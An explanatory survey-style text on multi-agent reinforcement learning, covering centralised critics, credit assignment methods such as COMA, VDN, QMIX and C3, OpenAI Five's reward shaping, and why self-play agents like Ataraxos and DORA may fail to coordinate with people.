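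In a less compute-intensive approach, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent two or three separate policies and picked one at random for each game, so that its opponents could not specialise against a single policy. In their competitive tasks, agents trained this way outperformed agents with one policy each.

### Critics that know what everyone did

Using a population changes whom an agent trains against. Another method gives the training program more information through a *centralised critic*. A critic is a network that estimates returns during training. In hide-and-seek, for example, the value function had access to information hidden from the agents.

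Lowe and colleagues built a method called MADDPG around this idea. Each agent has its own critic, which takes the observations and actions of all the agents as input. Separate critics allow the agents to have different or even opposed rewards. The transition probabilities at the start of this section shifted because agent $i$ did not know the others' actions and had to average over their policies. Given everyone's actions, the next state depends only on the rules of the game, however much the policies change.

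This makes old records usable again. To learn from a stored transition, agent $i$'s critic moves its estimate towards

$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(\mathbf{o}', a_1', \dots, a_n'),$$

where $\mathbf{o}'$ is what all the agents observed next. The next actions $a_1', \dots, a_n'$ do not come from the record. The program computes them with recent copies of the agents' policies. The record supplies only what followed from a particular set of actions, and that stays true.

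*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of remedies, describes centralised critics as addressing the problem for this reason. They address only part of it, because although the probability of each next state no longer shifts, the value of that state still depends on how the other agents will act from then on. The value the critic is trained to estimate therefore keeps changing as those agents learn. A centralised critic also doesn't prevent the circling in matching pennies, which happens even though each player knows the exact slope of its payoff.

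The benefit of MADDPG was still large in one of Lowe and colleagues' tests. A speaker had to tell a listener which of three coloured landmarks to go to. The listener could see the landmarks but did not know which one was the target. With several standard single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the three landmarks. With MADDPG, it reached the right landmark 84.0% of the time after 25,000 episodes.

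MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because newer methods often perform better. One of these is MAPPO, which also uses a centralised critic but combines it with PPO.

### Who earned the reward?

Lowe and colleagues suggest that the single-agent methods failed because training can penalise the speaker for a correct message. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener walks the wrong way, their shared reward falls. More agents make this worse. If $N$ agents each press a button with probability ½, and the team earns 1 only if they all press, a game produces a useful update with probability $0.5^N$, which is one game in 8 for three agents and one in 1,024 for ten. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the chance of a step in the right direction shrinks exponentially as the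 team grows.

One way to give each agent clearer feedback is the *difference reward*. It compares the team's reward with what the team would have earned if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$ instead, while everyone else did the same as before:

$$D_i = r(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - r(s, c_i, a_{-i})$$

Take a box that needs two lifters and pays the team 10 if it goes up. The default action is not to help.

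| Agents lifting | Team reward | Team reward with one lifter fewer | Credit to each lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each agent's credit measures how much its own choice mattered. The credits are not shares of the reward, since they add up to 20 with two lifters and to zero with three. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any change in that action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

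Each agent's credit is correct if only that agent changes what it does, but agents that learn together change at the same time. When three agents lift a box that needs only two, each gets no credit because the other two could lift it without help. If lifting takes a little effort, each would do better to stop, and if two of them stop in the same update, the box stays on the ground. Learning to lift in the first place is also hard. A lone lifter gets no credit, so the agents discover lifting only when two of them happen to try it in the same game.

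In practice, a difference reward requires somebody to choose the default action and to find out what would have happened after it, usually by running an extra simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method, COMA, that needs neither. It trains one centralised critic, $Q$, to estimate the team's return from the state and everyone's actions, and then asks the critic about the alternatives. Agent $i$'s advantage is

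$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i}),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed. The sum replaces the default action with an average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by its own policy. Suppose exactly one other agent is lifting, and agent $i$ lifts with probability 0.6. The average is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, so lifting has an advantage of 4 and not lifting has one of −6. If two others are already lifting, both choices have an advantage of 0.

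Subtracting the average removes noise that came from the teammates without biasing training. The average is the same whichever action the agent picks, and the agent's action probabilities always sum to one, so the effects of the subtracted term cancel on average.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, where each unit had its own policy and could see only as far as it could shoot. All units received the same reward, based mostly on damage and on winning. The table shows the mean percentage of battles won over 35 training runs. For independent learners, it gives the result of the better of two versions on each map. The third column gives results for a method similar to COMA, with a centralised critic but without the counterfactual average.

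| Units on each side | Independent learners | Centralised critic only | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

On three of the four maps, centralising the critic accounts for more of the gain over independent learning than the counterfactual average does, though the average still adds 4 to 10 points. On the last map, which mixes two types of unit, every learned policy did worse on average than a rule under which units run into range and attack the enemies one at a time.

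### Splitting up the team's value

Another approach doesn't ask about alternatives. It tries to learn a separate value for each agent such that the values combine into the team's. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, wanted to prevent what they call the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned to earn the shared reward, a teammate's experiments mostly get in its way, and the teammate may learn to do nothing. Their method, VDN, assumes that the team's value is a sum:

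$$Q_{tot} = Q_1(o_1, a_1) + \dots + Q_n(o_n, a_n)$$

Training fits only the sum of the agents' values to the team's reward, and each agent's share of that sum is learned through this fit. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. Because the terms are added together, these separate choices also maximise the total, so the agents don't need to communicate.

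Treating the team's value as a sum of one term per agent is a strong assumption, and it fails even for the box. With two agents, lifting is worth 10 if both do it and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of actions are equally common in the data, the closest sum gives 7.5 when both lift, 2.5 when only one lifts and −2.5 when neither does. Lifting together still ranks first, but the values are wrong.

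*QMIX* (2018) loosened the assumption. A mixing network combines the agents' values into $Q_{tot}$, and it can be any function that never falls when one agent's value rises. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes the condition as

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Each agent can still choose using only its own value, because raising that value never lowers the team's value. The mixing network can also change with the state of the game, so an agent's value can count for more in some situations than in others. QMIX can represent the box example exactly, because lifting is never worse than not lifting.

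Under this condition, as *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, each agent's ranking of its own actions in $Q_{tot}$ stays the same whatever the other agents do. $Q_{tot}$ therefore cannot exactly represent a game in which the better action depends on what a teammate is doing at the same moment. In the road game, keeping left is better if the other driver keeps left and worse if they keep right, so no monotonic function can match the payoffs. If all four combinations are equally common, one of the closest fits gives 1 to both keeping left and ⅓ to each of the others. Both keeping right is just as good as both keeping left, but this fit rates it no higher than a crash. The drivers could still coordinate on the left, but the values would mislead anyone who used them to judge other conventions.

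### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five faced both difficulties at a far larger scale than any of the experiments above. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of self-play that ended with a 2–0 victory over the world champions. The system used 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games in a public trial, although players abandoned many of these games and 29 teams beat it at least once.

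Five copies of one network with 159 million parameters controlled a team. In 80% of training games, the opponent was the latest version of the network, and in the other 20% it was an older one. Berner and colleagues wanted to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle a range of opponents because a few strategies are enough to beat its recent self. They gave each of the $N$ saved versions a quality score $q_i$ and chose version $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current agent beat version $i$, the score changed to

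$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}.$$

A version's score did not change when it beat the current agent, so versions the agent could beat easily were gradually chosen less often, while those that still gave it trouble stayed in use. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for frequently chosen opponents having more chances to lose. The choice narrowed to recent versions when the agent was improving quickly and widened again when progress slowed.

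Stale data was a serious problem. At first the machines that played the games sent in their data only when a game ended. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and training on it was often useless or harmful. In later tests, learning slowed significantly when the data was about eight published versions of the network behind, a delay of only a few minutes in a run that lasted months. The final system sent data about every 30 seconds of play. Some of this damage comes from PPO rather than non-stationarity, because PPO works less well on data from an older version of the learner's own policy. In self-play the two effects occur together, since the learner and its opponent are the same network.

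Berner and colleagues relied mainly on a detailed reward for credit assignment. Every hero on the team received 5 when the team won and 6 when it destroyed a barracks. A hero also received 0.006 for each unit of gold it earned and lost 1 for dying. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already brought so much reward that the designers wanted to reduce the total. They chose these numbers at the start from their knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later.

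If both teams earned reward for gathering gold, both might benefit from a long, peaceful match. Berner and colleagues made the reward zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's own, so that a team gained only by doing better than its opponents. For every ten minutes of play, they also reduced all rewards by 40%, except the reward for winning, because heroes grow so powerful late in the game that later rewards would otherwise have outweighed earlier ones.

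The remaining question was how far teammates should share. If hero $i$ earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho,$$

where $\tau$ is the *team spirit*. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0$ the first hero keeps all 10. With $\tau = 0.3$ it gets 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each, and with $\tau = 1$ everyone gets 2.

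Full sharing ($\tau = 1$) gives the heroes the right goal, since only the team can win, but it also adds noise from four teammates to each hero's feedback. Berner and colleagues therefore started $\tau$ at 0.3 and raised it during training, up to 1 in one of their two long runs. In smaller test runs, $\tau = 0$ was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best late in training, but these test runs covered only the early part.

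Reward sharing can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied a nearly identical weight in the stag hunt, where two players earn 2 each by hunting together, a player who forages always earns 1, and a lone hunter loses some amount. If that loss is 2, a selfish player should hunt only if its partner hunts with a probability above ¾. If the player weights both players' rewards equally, the threshold falls to ⅜, so learners reach the better equilibrium from a wider range of starting points. In their simulations, making just one of the two players share rewards in this way helped.

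Agents could learn without the detailed reward, though much more slowly. In a small experiment, agents rewarded only for the final result still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. Large-scale training probably provided some of the benefit that COMA gets from counterfactuals. Each update drew on up to 2.9 million time steps, and averaging over so many games removes much of the noise from teammates. Few projects have the computing resources to do this.

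### Credit in teams of language models

Credit assignment has also become a central problem in training teams of language models with reinforcement learning. In a typical team, one model writes a plan, another carries it out, and a third checks the result, but the team often receives only one score at the end. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists eight levels at which credit can apply, from the whole team down to single tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. Three of them have no clear counterpart in earlier work on teams: roles, messages, and the *orchestrator*, a component that decides whether to create more agents and what to ask of them. The survey finds little research on credit for messages or for the orchestrator.

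*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes the old problem of lazy agents, which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent difficulty in teams of language models. One response is to measure how much an agent's message changes what happens next, for instance by sampling a different message in its place.

Another difficulty comes from GRPO, a popular method for training single models. It generates several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average, so it doesn't need a trained critic. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that learning becomes unstable when agents with different roles share one average. If planners usually score 0.8 and checkers 0.2, almost everything a planner does looks good against a shared average of 0.5, and almost everything a checker does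 looks bad. The survey also reports that one method designed to fix this converged where standard multi-agent GRPO diverged, and improved results on mathematics by 5.6%. Other researchers have replaced the critic with a language model that reads the team's whole conversation and describes what each agent contributed.

COMA used a critic because nobody could rewind a StarCraft battle to see what a different move would have led to. A conversation is easier to rewind, so C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), goes back to a chosen message, replaces it with an alternative from the same model, and lets the rest of the team continue to the final score. C3 is close to a difference reward, but it compares the message with others the agent might have written rather than with a fixed default.

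The main team tested with C3 has two agents, a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that writes the solution. For each question, C3 generates two plans and four solutions to each. Suppose three of the four solutions to plan A are correct, and one of the four to plan B. Plan A then gets a credit of ¾ − ¼ = ½, and plan B gets −½. C3 compares each solution only with the other three that follow the same plan, so the one wrong solution to plan A gets −1 and each correct one gets ⅓. A method that gave the whole run a single score would have penalised plan A for the Actor's mistake.

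Chen and colleagues checked the credits against an estimate based on 16 fresh continuations of each message. C3 used four continuations, and its ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with that estimate. Two separate 16-continuation estimates had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 could not have scored much higher. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29.

Teams trained with these credits also performed better. C3 teams solved 82.8% of the mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, and 69.3% for MAPPO. On two easier sets, where all three methods scored above 92%, C3 led MAGRPO by at most 0.2 points. These tests limited answers to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.26 points, and MAPPO by 1.17.

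The method works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has edited a live website, for example, restoring the recorded text will not undo the edits. The method's rankings also become less reliable in longer teams. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Noise roughly doubled between the shortest chain and the longest, but the real differences in value between opening messages shrank by a factor of about 25. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the final score, so there was very little credit to assign.

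## Why can a strategy that wins in self-play fail among people?

Suppose self-play overcomes non-stationarity and credit assignment problems and reaches an equilibrium. Each copy of the policy is then a best response to the other copies, but people play differently from those copies. This difference doesn't make the policy any less safe to use in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can make the policy useless in a game where players gain by cooperating.

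### Why unfamiliar play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game

John von Neumann proved the central result, the *minimax theorem*, in 1928. Let $u$ be the first player's expected payoff, so that the second player's is $-u$. If both players can randomise, then

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) = v.$$

On the left side, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the opponent commits first. In matching pennies without randomising, whoever commits first loses, so the left side is −1 and the right side is 1. If the players can randomise by tossing coins, both sides are 0 and committing first is no disadvantage. $v$ is called the value of the game.

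A strategy that achieves the maximum on the left earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. If the game favours neither side, the player will not lose on average, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

Equilibrium strategies have this guarantee, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium they come from. Suppose self-play has found the equilibrium $(a, b)$, while people play a different one, $(a', b')$. Then

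$$u(a,b) \ge u(a',b) \ge u(a',b') \ge u(a,b') \ge u(a,b).$$

The first and third steps hold because the first player cannot gain by unilaterally deviating from an equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because the second player cannot lower $u$ that way. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. A program that learned $a$ against its own copies therefore does just as well against a person who plays $b'$.

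The guarantee only sets a minimum for the average result. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against somebody who always plays rock, whereas paper would win every time. In more complicated games, though, people make mistakes that hurt their results even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them.

### A Stratego program that plays unlike people

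Stratego is a board game in which two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of theirs. Players usually win by capturing the enemy's Flag. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos, which was trained on about 160 million games against itself, without any human games, at a cost of less than $8,000.

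One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Hidden information makes self-play prone to circling, as in matching pennies, and Sokota and colleagues used a similar remedy. They penalised the move network for departing from random moves, then weakened the penalty as the policy improved, so that it stabilised early training without limiting the final policy.

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer had a good chance to find a weakness, because the games were spread over three weeks, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. At the Stratego World Championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

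Twenty games against one person cannot rule out a weakness, and the margin was smaller in Barrage, a faster variant. Niemeijer lost both 50-game series of Barrage, but he won 21 games against a version that chose its moves without searching ahead and 14 against the full program.

Players noticed that Ataraxos arranged and moved its pieces differently from human experts. It put valuable pieces at or near the front more often than people do, and more often hid its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. Its pieces were hard to identify from the way they moved. It rarely used some common bluffs but tried others that people consider far too risky. When it was losing, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players consider rude. Ataraxos had no partner, so confusing the other player could only help it, but a human partner might have found it impossible to work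 with.

Even here, a good record against copies of itself would not have been enough for Ataraxos to play well against other opponents. Before each move, the program simulates continuations in which its own move network plays both sides, then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. A penalty keeps the result close to what the move network would have done. This search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 on the Elo scale, also used in chess. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, because the search had fitted the policy to quirks of the move network that other opponents did not share. A best response to one particular opponent lacks the minimax guarantee that equilibrium strategies have, even if that opponent is a copy of the player.

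Self-play has had similar success in other two-player contests. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game, rewarding it only for winning. After a week of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### What cooperation changes

Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player version, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25. Unlike its win against Niemeijer, this score measures how well Ataraxos plays with itself, because it played both hands. The minimax theorem gives no guarantee about how well it would play with anyone else.

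In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever a player loses by deviating alone from an equilibrium goes to the other player, so a stranger's unexpected move can't hurt you. When two players share a payoff, the partner loses whatever the deviator loses. The second and fourth steps of the chain in the proof above fail in this case because they require the players' interests to be opposed. This is why drivers from different equilibria of the road game crash.

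Bakhtin and colleagues argued in 2022 that self-play doesn't guarantee good results with people in cooperative games, even with infinite computation and memory, because any number of conventions may work and people may use only a few of them. For example, agents that learned from scratch to cooperate by sending each other text would almost certainly not end up writing English, so an English speaker could not work with them.

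A zero-sum game can still reward cooperation if it has more than two players. When three people compete for a fixed prize, two of them can gain at the third's expense, but they have to coordinate on how. The need to coordinate varies among games with many players. Self-play has produced strong programs for six-player poker, which is highly adversarial. It also worked in Dota 2, which Bakhtin and colleagues treat as equivalent to a two-player game because the members of each team share all their information.

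### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a small game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If nothing distinguishes the levers, the strangers can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten. Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1.

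When a policy that chooses lever $i$ with probability $p_i$ is paired with a copy of itself, choosing an ordinary lever earns $p_i$ on average, because the copy chooses the same lever that often. Choosing the odd lever earns $0.9p_i$. As in the road game, a small initial lead grows until both copies choose the same lever every time. If the policy starts out choosing all ten levers about equally often, the copies settle on an ordinary lever and earn 1. They could settle on the odd lever only if the initial policy chose it at least 11% more often than any other. A method that looks only for the highest team score would never choose the odd lever.

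The nine ordinary levers are interchangeable, so different training runs end up on different ones. Two agents from separate runs agree with probability

$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{9},$$

and their expected score is about 0.11. If both had chosen the odd lever, they would have earned 0.9, about eight times as much. The policy with the better score in training therefore does far worse with strangers.

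Practicing together would not help these agents, because their policies no longer change. One pair in nine scores 1 in every game, and the rest always score 0. If a task involves three such independent choices in a row, only one in 729 pairs of separately trained agents agrees on all three.

Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two ordinary levers. Self-play chooses arbitrarily between symmetric options, and both copies of the policy learn the same choice. Their method, Other-Play, trains the policy with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, so it learns to choose the one lever that differs from the rest.

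People can often coordinate without this kind of reasoning because they share a background. In a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends have lost each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. They can each pick a famous landmark, and an obvious choice like this is called a *focal point*. Agents trained from scratch lack this background, but pretrained language models have it, which makes them harder to test with the lever game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has to number the levers so that the models can name them, but the numbers could become focal points. The study therefore gives each player its own random numbering, which stays fixed across repeated rounds.

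### When self-play finds the worse equilibrium

The levers that self-play chooses are at least as good as any others for the agents that trained together. But in the stag hunt, self-play can settle on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, including those agents.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied a version in which two players earn 4 each by hunting the stag together and 1 each if both go for hares. If only one hunts the stag, the other earns 3 and the hunter takes a large loss. Suppose that the loss is 5, and that a player's partner hunts with probability $\theta$. Hunting is better when

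$$4\theta - 5(1-\theta) > 3\theta + (1-\theta),$$

which simplifies to $\theta > 6/7$. A policy that trains against its own copy and starts below 6/7 will therefore learn to catch hares. If its starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it learns to hunt the stag only one time in seven.

Tang and colleagues proved a bound on how often two separate learners reach the better equilibrium. Both start below the threshold with probability $(6/7)^2$, or about 73%, and each then pushes the other towards hares, so the pair reaches the better equilibrium at most 27% of the time. If a lone hunter loses 100, the threshold rises to 101/102 and the bound falls to 2%. In their experiments, ten runs of PPO at each of four loss sizes rarely reached the better equilibrium, and did so less often as the loss grew.

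Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the same effect in terms of each equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. A basin's size depends on what happens when players fail to coordinate, which they do in neither equilibrium. A large penalty for hunting alone can therefore keep learners from hunting the stag, even though neither player would incur it once both had learned to hunt together.

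To address this, Tang and colleagues train policies on many versions of the game with random payoffs, then test them in the original game and keep the best. They proved that in the stag hunt, training on $N$ versions misses the better equilibrium with probability at most $0.6^N$, which is 0.6% for ten versions. The method works when the payoffs determine which equilibrium is better, but a designer can't use it to find out which of nine identical levers other people use.

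A policy that settled on hares could also harm people without the harm showing up in its own reward. If it met a person who hunts, it would earn 3 instead of its usual 1, while the person would lose 5. An evaluation that recorded only the agent's reward would count this as a success.

### How DORA learned Diplomacy

These small games show that separately trained agents can fail to coordinate, but not that this happens in games people actually play. The best early evidence came from Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, players secretly write orders for all their units, and the orders take effect simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they must form alliances through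 their moves. If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares.

A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders in a turn, far too many to examine. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with this using DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), which has two networks. One proposes orders, and the other estimates how well each player will eventually do from a given position. On each turn of a training game, the program works as follows.

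1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. The value network estimates what would follow from different combinations of these.
3. A procedure called regret matching looks for an equilibrium of this single turn. Over 256 rounds, it shifts each player towards orders that would have done better than the ones the player chose.
4. The double oracle step takes one of the likelier sets of orders, rewrites the orders of a few neighbouring units, and tests about 1,000 such variants. If the best one is clearly better than the player's current mix, the program adds it to the candidates and computes the equilibrium again.
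5. The players draw their orders from the equilibrium, with occasional random exploration.

Training then moves the proposal network towards the equilibrium's choices and the value network towards the equilibrium's expected result:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of the combined orders $a$ at the equilibrium, and $f(s,a)$ is the position they lead to.

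The fourth step matters because a single overlooked reply can make an evaluation wrong. In one position, Austria had more than four million legal sets of orders, but only two could dislodge a French army that threatened Austrian supply centres. An earlier version of the program, playing France, considered neither and rated its position as strong. Human opponents quickly found these orders.

Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an exact version of this method, with a table in place of the networks, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, with five of the variant's top players as opponents, including the one ranked first. The players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its combined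 score was 87%, or the 78% mentioned earlier after subtracting the luck in its own random choices. None of the five had a winning record against DORA, though a program trained specifically to exploit it could beat it.

### One player against six

There is no such proof for the full game. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch for seven players and tested it by placing one agent among six copies of another. If all seven were equally good, each would average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

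Two of the comparison agents, DipNet and SearchBot, came from earlier work. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games. The third agent used DORA's learning method but started from networks trained on human games. A fixed network that imitated people proposed the candidate orders throughout its training games. The table gives average scores in per cent.

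| Single player | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

If DORA and SearchBot differed only in strength, the stronger one would score above 14.3% among copies of the weaker one. For example, one SearchBot scored 49.4% among six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% among six SearchBots. But DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% among copies of the other. DORA fell short by only about two standard errors, but it still did no better than average among SearchBots, even though copies of DORA held a single SearchBot to 1.1%.

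Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time with a different random seed. One agent from the first run scored 7.5% when playing against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. Because the two runs differed only in their seed, this is the clearest evidence for incompatible equilibria, like those of two agents that settled on different levers.

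The rules of Diplomacy explain how this could happen. Suppose two players want to drive a third out of a region. Either could attack with the other's support, and they could start in any of several places. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so it is wasted if the other player makes a different attack. Copies of one policy have learned which attack to expect from each other, which puts an outsider who hasn't learned this at a disadvantage when the copies support one another.

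The human-initialised agent shows how much the starting point matters. Among six SearchBots it scored 36.3%, more than three times DORA's score, so this learning method can produce an agent that plays very well with human-like agents. Among DORAs it did almost as badly as SearchBot. An earlier experiment with a different learning method had a similar result. Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2022 that self-play had made an agent based on DipNet stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitate people.

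The researchers could not prove that seven DORAs form an equilibrium, in which each is a best response to the others, because nobody can check every alternative strategy in a game this size. The evidence for one is that every outsider they tried among six DORAs, including the other DORA run, did much worse than average. The experiment also used programs that resemble human players instead of people, who might have adapted to DORA's habits during a game.

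### Was DORA just undertrained?

A simpler explanation is that DORA had not finished learning. Seven-player games are four to five times as long as two-player ones and need more computation on each turn, so Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network for them. Perhaps with longer training DORA would have beaten the SearchBots too. The table shows how scores among six SearchBots changed with the number of network updates in their additional tests.

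| Agent | Updates | Score among six SearchBots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without the double oracle | 300,000 | 3.5 |
| The same agent, then trained with the double oracle | 360,000 | 8.0 |
| DORA | 600,000 | 11.0 |
| Human-initialised, human proposals | 50,000 | 36.3 |
| Human-initialised, human proposals | 100,000 | 34.3 |
| Human-initialised, human proposals | 300,000 | 28.4 |
| Human-initialised, own proposals | 100,000 | 20.5 |
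| Human-initialised, own proposals | 300,000 | 18.6 |

The first three rows partly support the undertraining explanation. The scores of agents trained from scratch were still rising, and the gap between DORA's 11.0% and an average score is small enough that further training might have closed it. But part of the rise probably came from the double oracle finding better orders, not just from more updates.

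But undertraining can't explain why SearchBot did so badly among DORAs. If DORA had barely learned the game, it would have been easy to beat, as DipNet was, and SearchBot would have scored far more than 1.1%. Undertraining also can't explain why the two DORA runs each scored well below 14.3% among copies of the other. If both were equally undertrained but played in the same style, each would have scored about 14.3%, and if one had learned more, it would have scored higher.

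The human-initialised agents also did worse among human-like players the longer they trained. With human proposals, the score fell by about eight points between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, more than chance would easily produce. It was lower still when the agent learned its own proposals, which gave it more freedom to move away from human play. The agent that did best among the SearchBots was the one whose training stopped earliest. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret the decline as drift towards equilibria that suit people less well. They did not report whether the agents grew stronger among their own copies over the same period, so some of the decline could come from training that went badly.

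## What happens when self-play agents have to cooperate with people?

DORA's trouble with unfamiliar conventions appeared in games against other programs. Researchers have mostly used two cooperative games, Overcooked and Hanabi, to test how self-play agents do with people. In both games, all the players share one score, so an agent gains nothing by confusing its partner.

### Two games that separate skill from compatibility

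In the simplified version of Overcooked that researchers use, two cooks work in a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns the team 20 points, and they serve as many as they can before time runs out. Each task is easy, but the cooks can block each other or both fetch a dish when the pot still needs an onion.

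In the card game Hanabi, players see every hand except their own and together build five stacks, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three cards that don't fit have been played. A perfect score is 25. Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning. Pointing out a green card might also mean "play it now", but this works only if both players use the same code.

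An agent's score with its own copy depends on its skill and on habits that the copy shares. If it scores much worse with an equally skilled but unfamiliar partner, much of its original score must have come from those shared habits. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game Hanabi as a test for AI, found that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired.

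### Self-play cooks with human partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared three main kinds of agent on five kitchen layouts. The first learned by plain self-play. The second learned in a population whose members trained together, with copies of the best replacing the worst. The third learned to cooperate with a clone of human players. To make the clone, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people on each layout and used *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict what people did in recorded data. A second clone, made from separate recordings, stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

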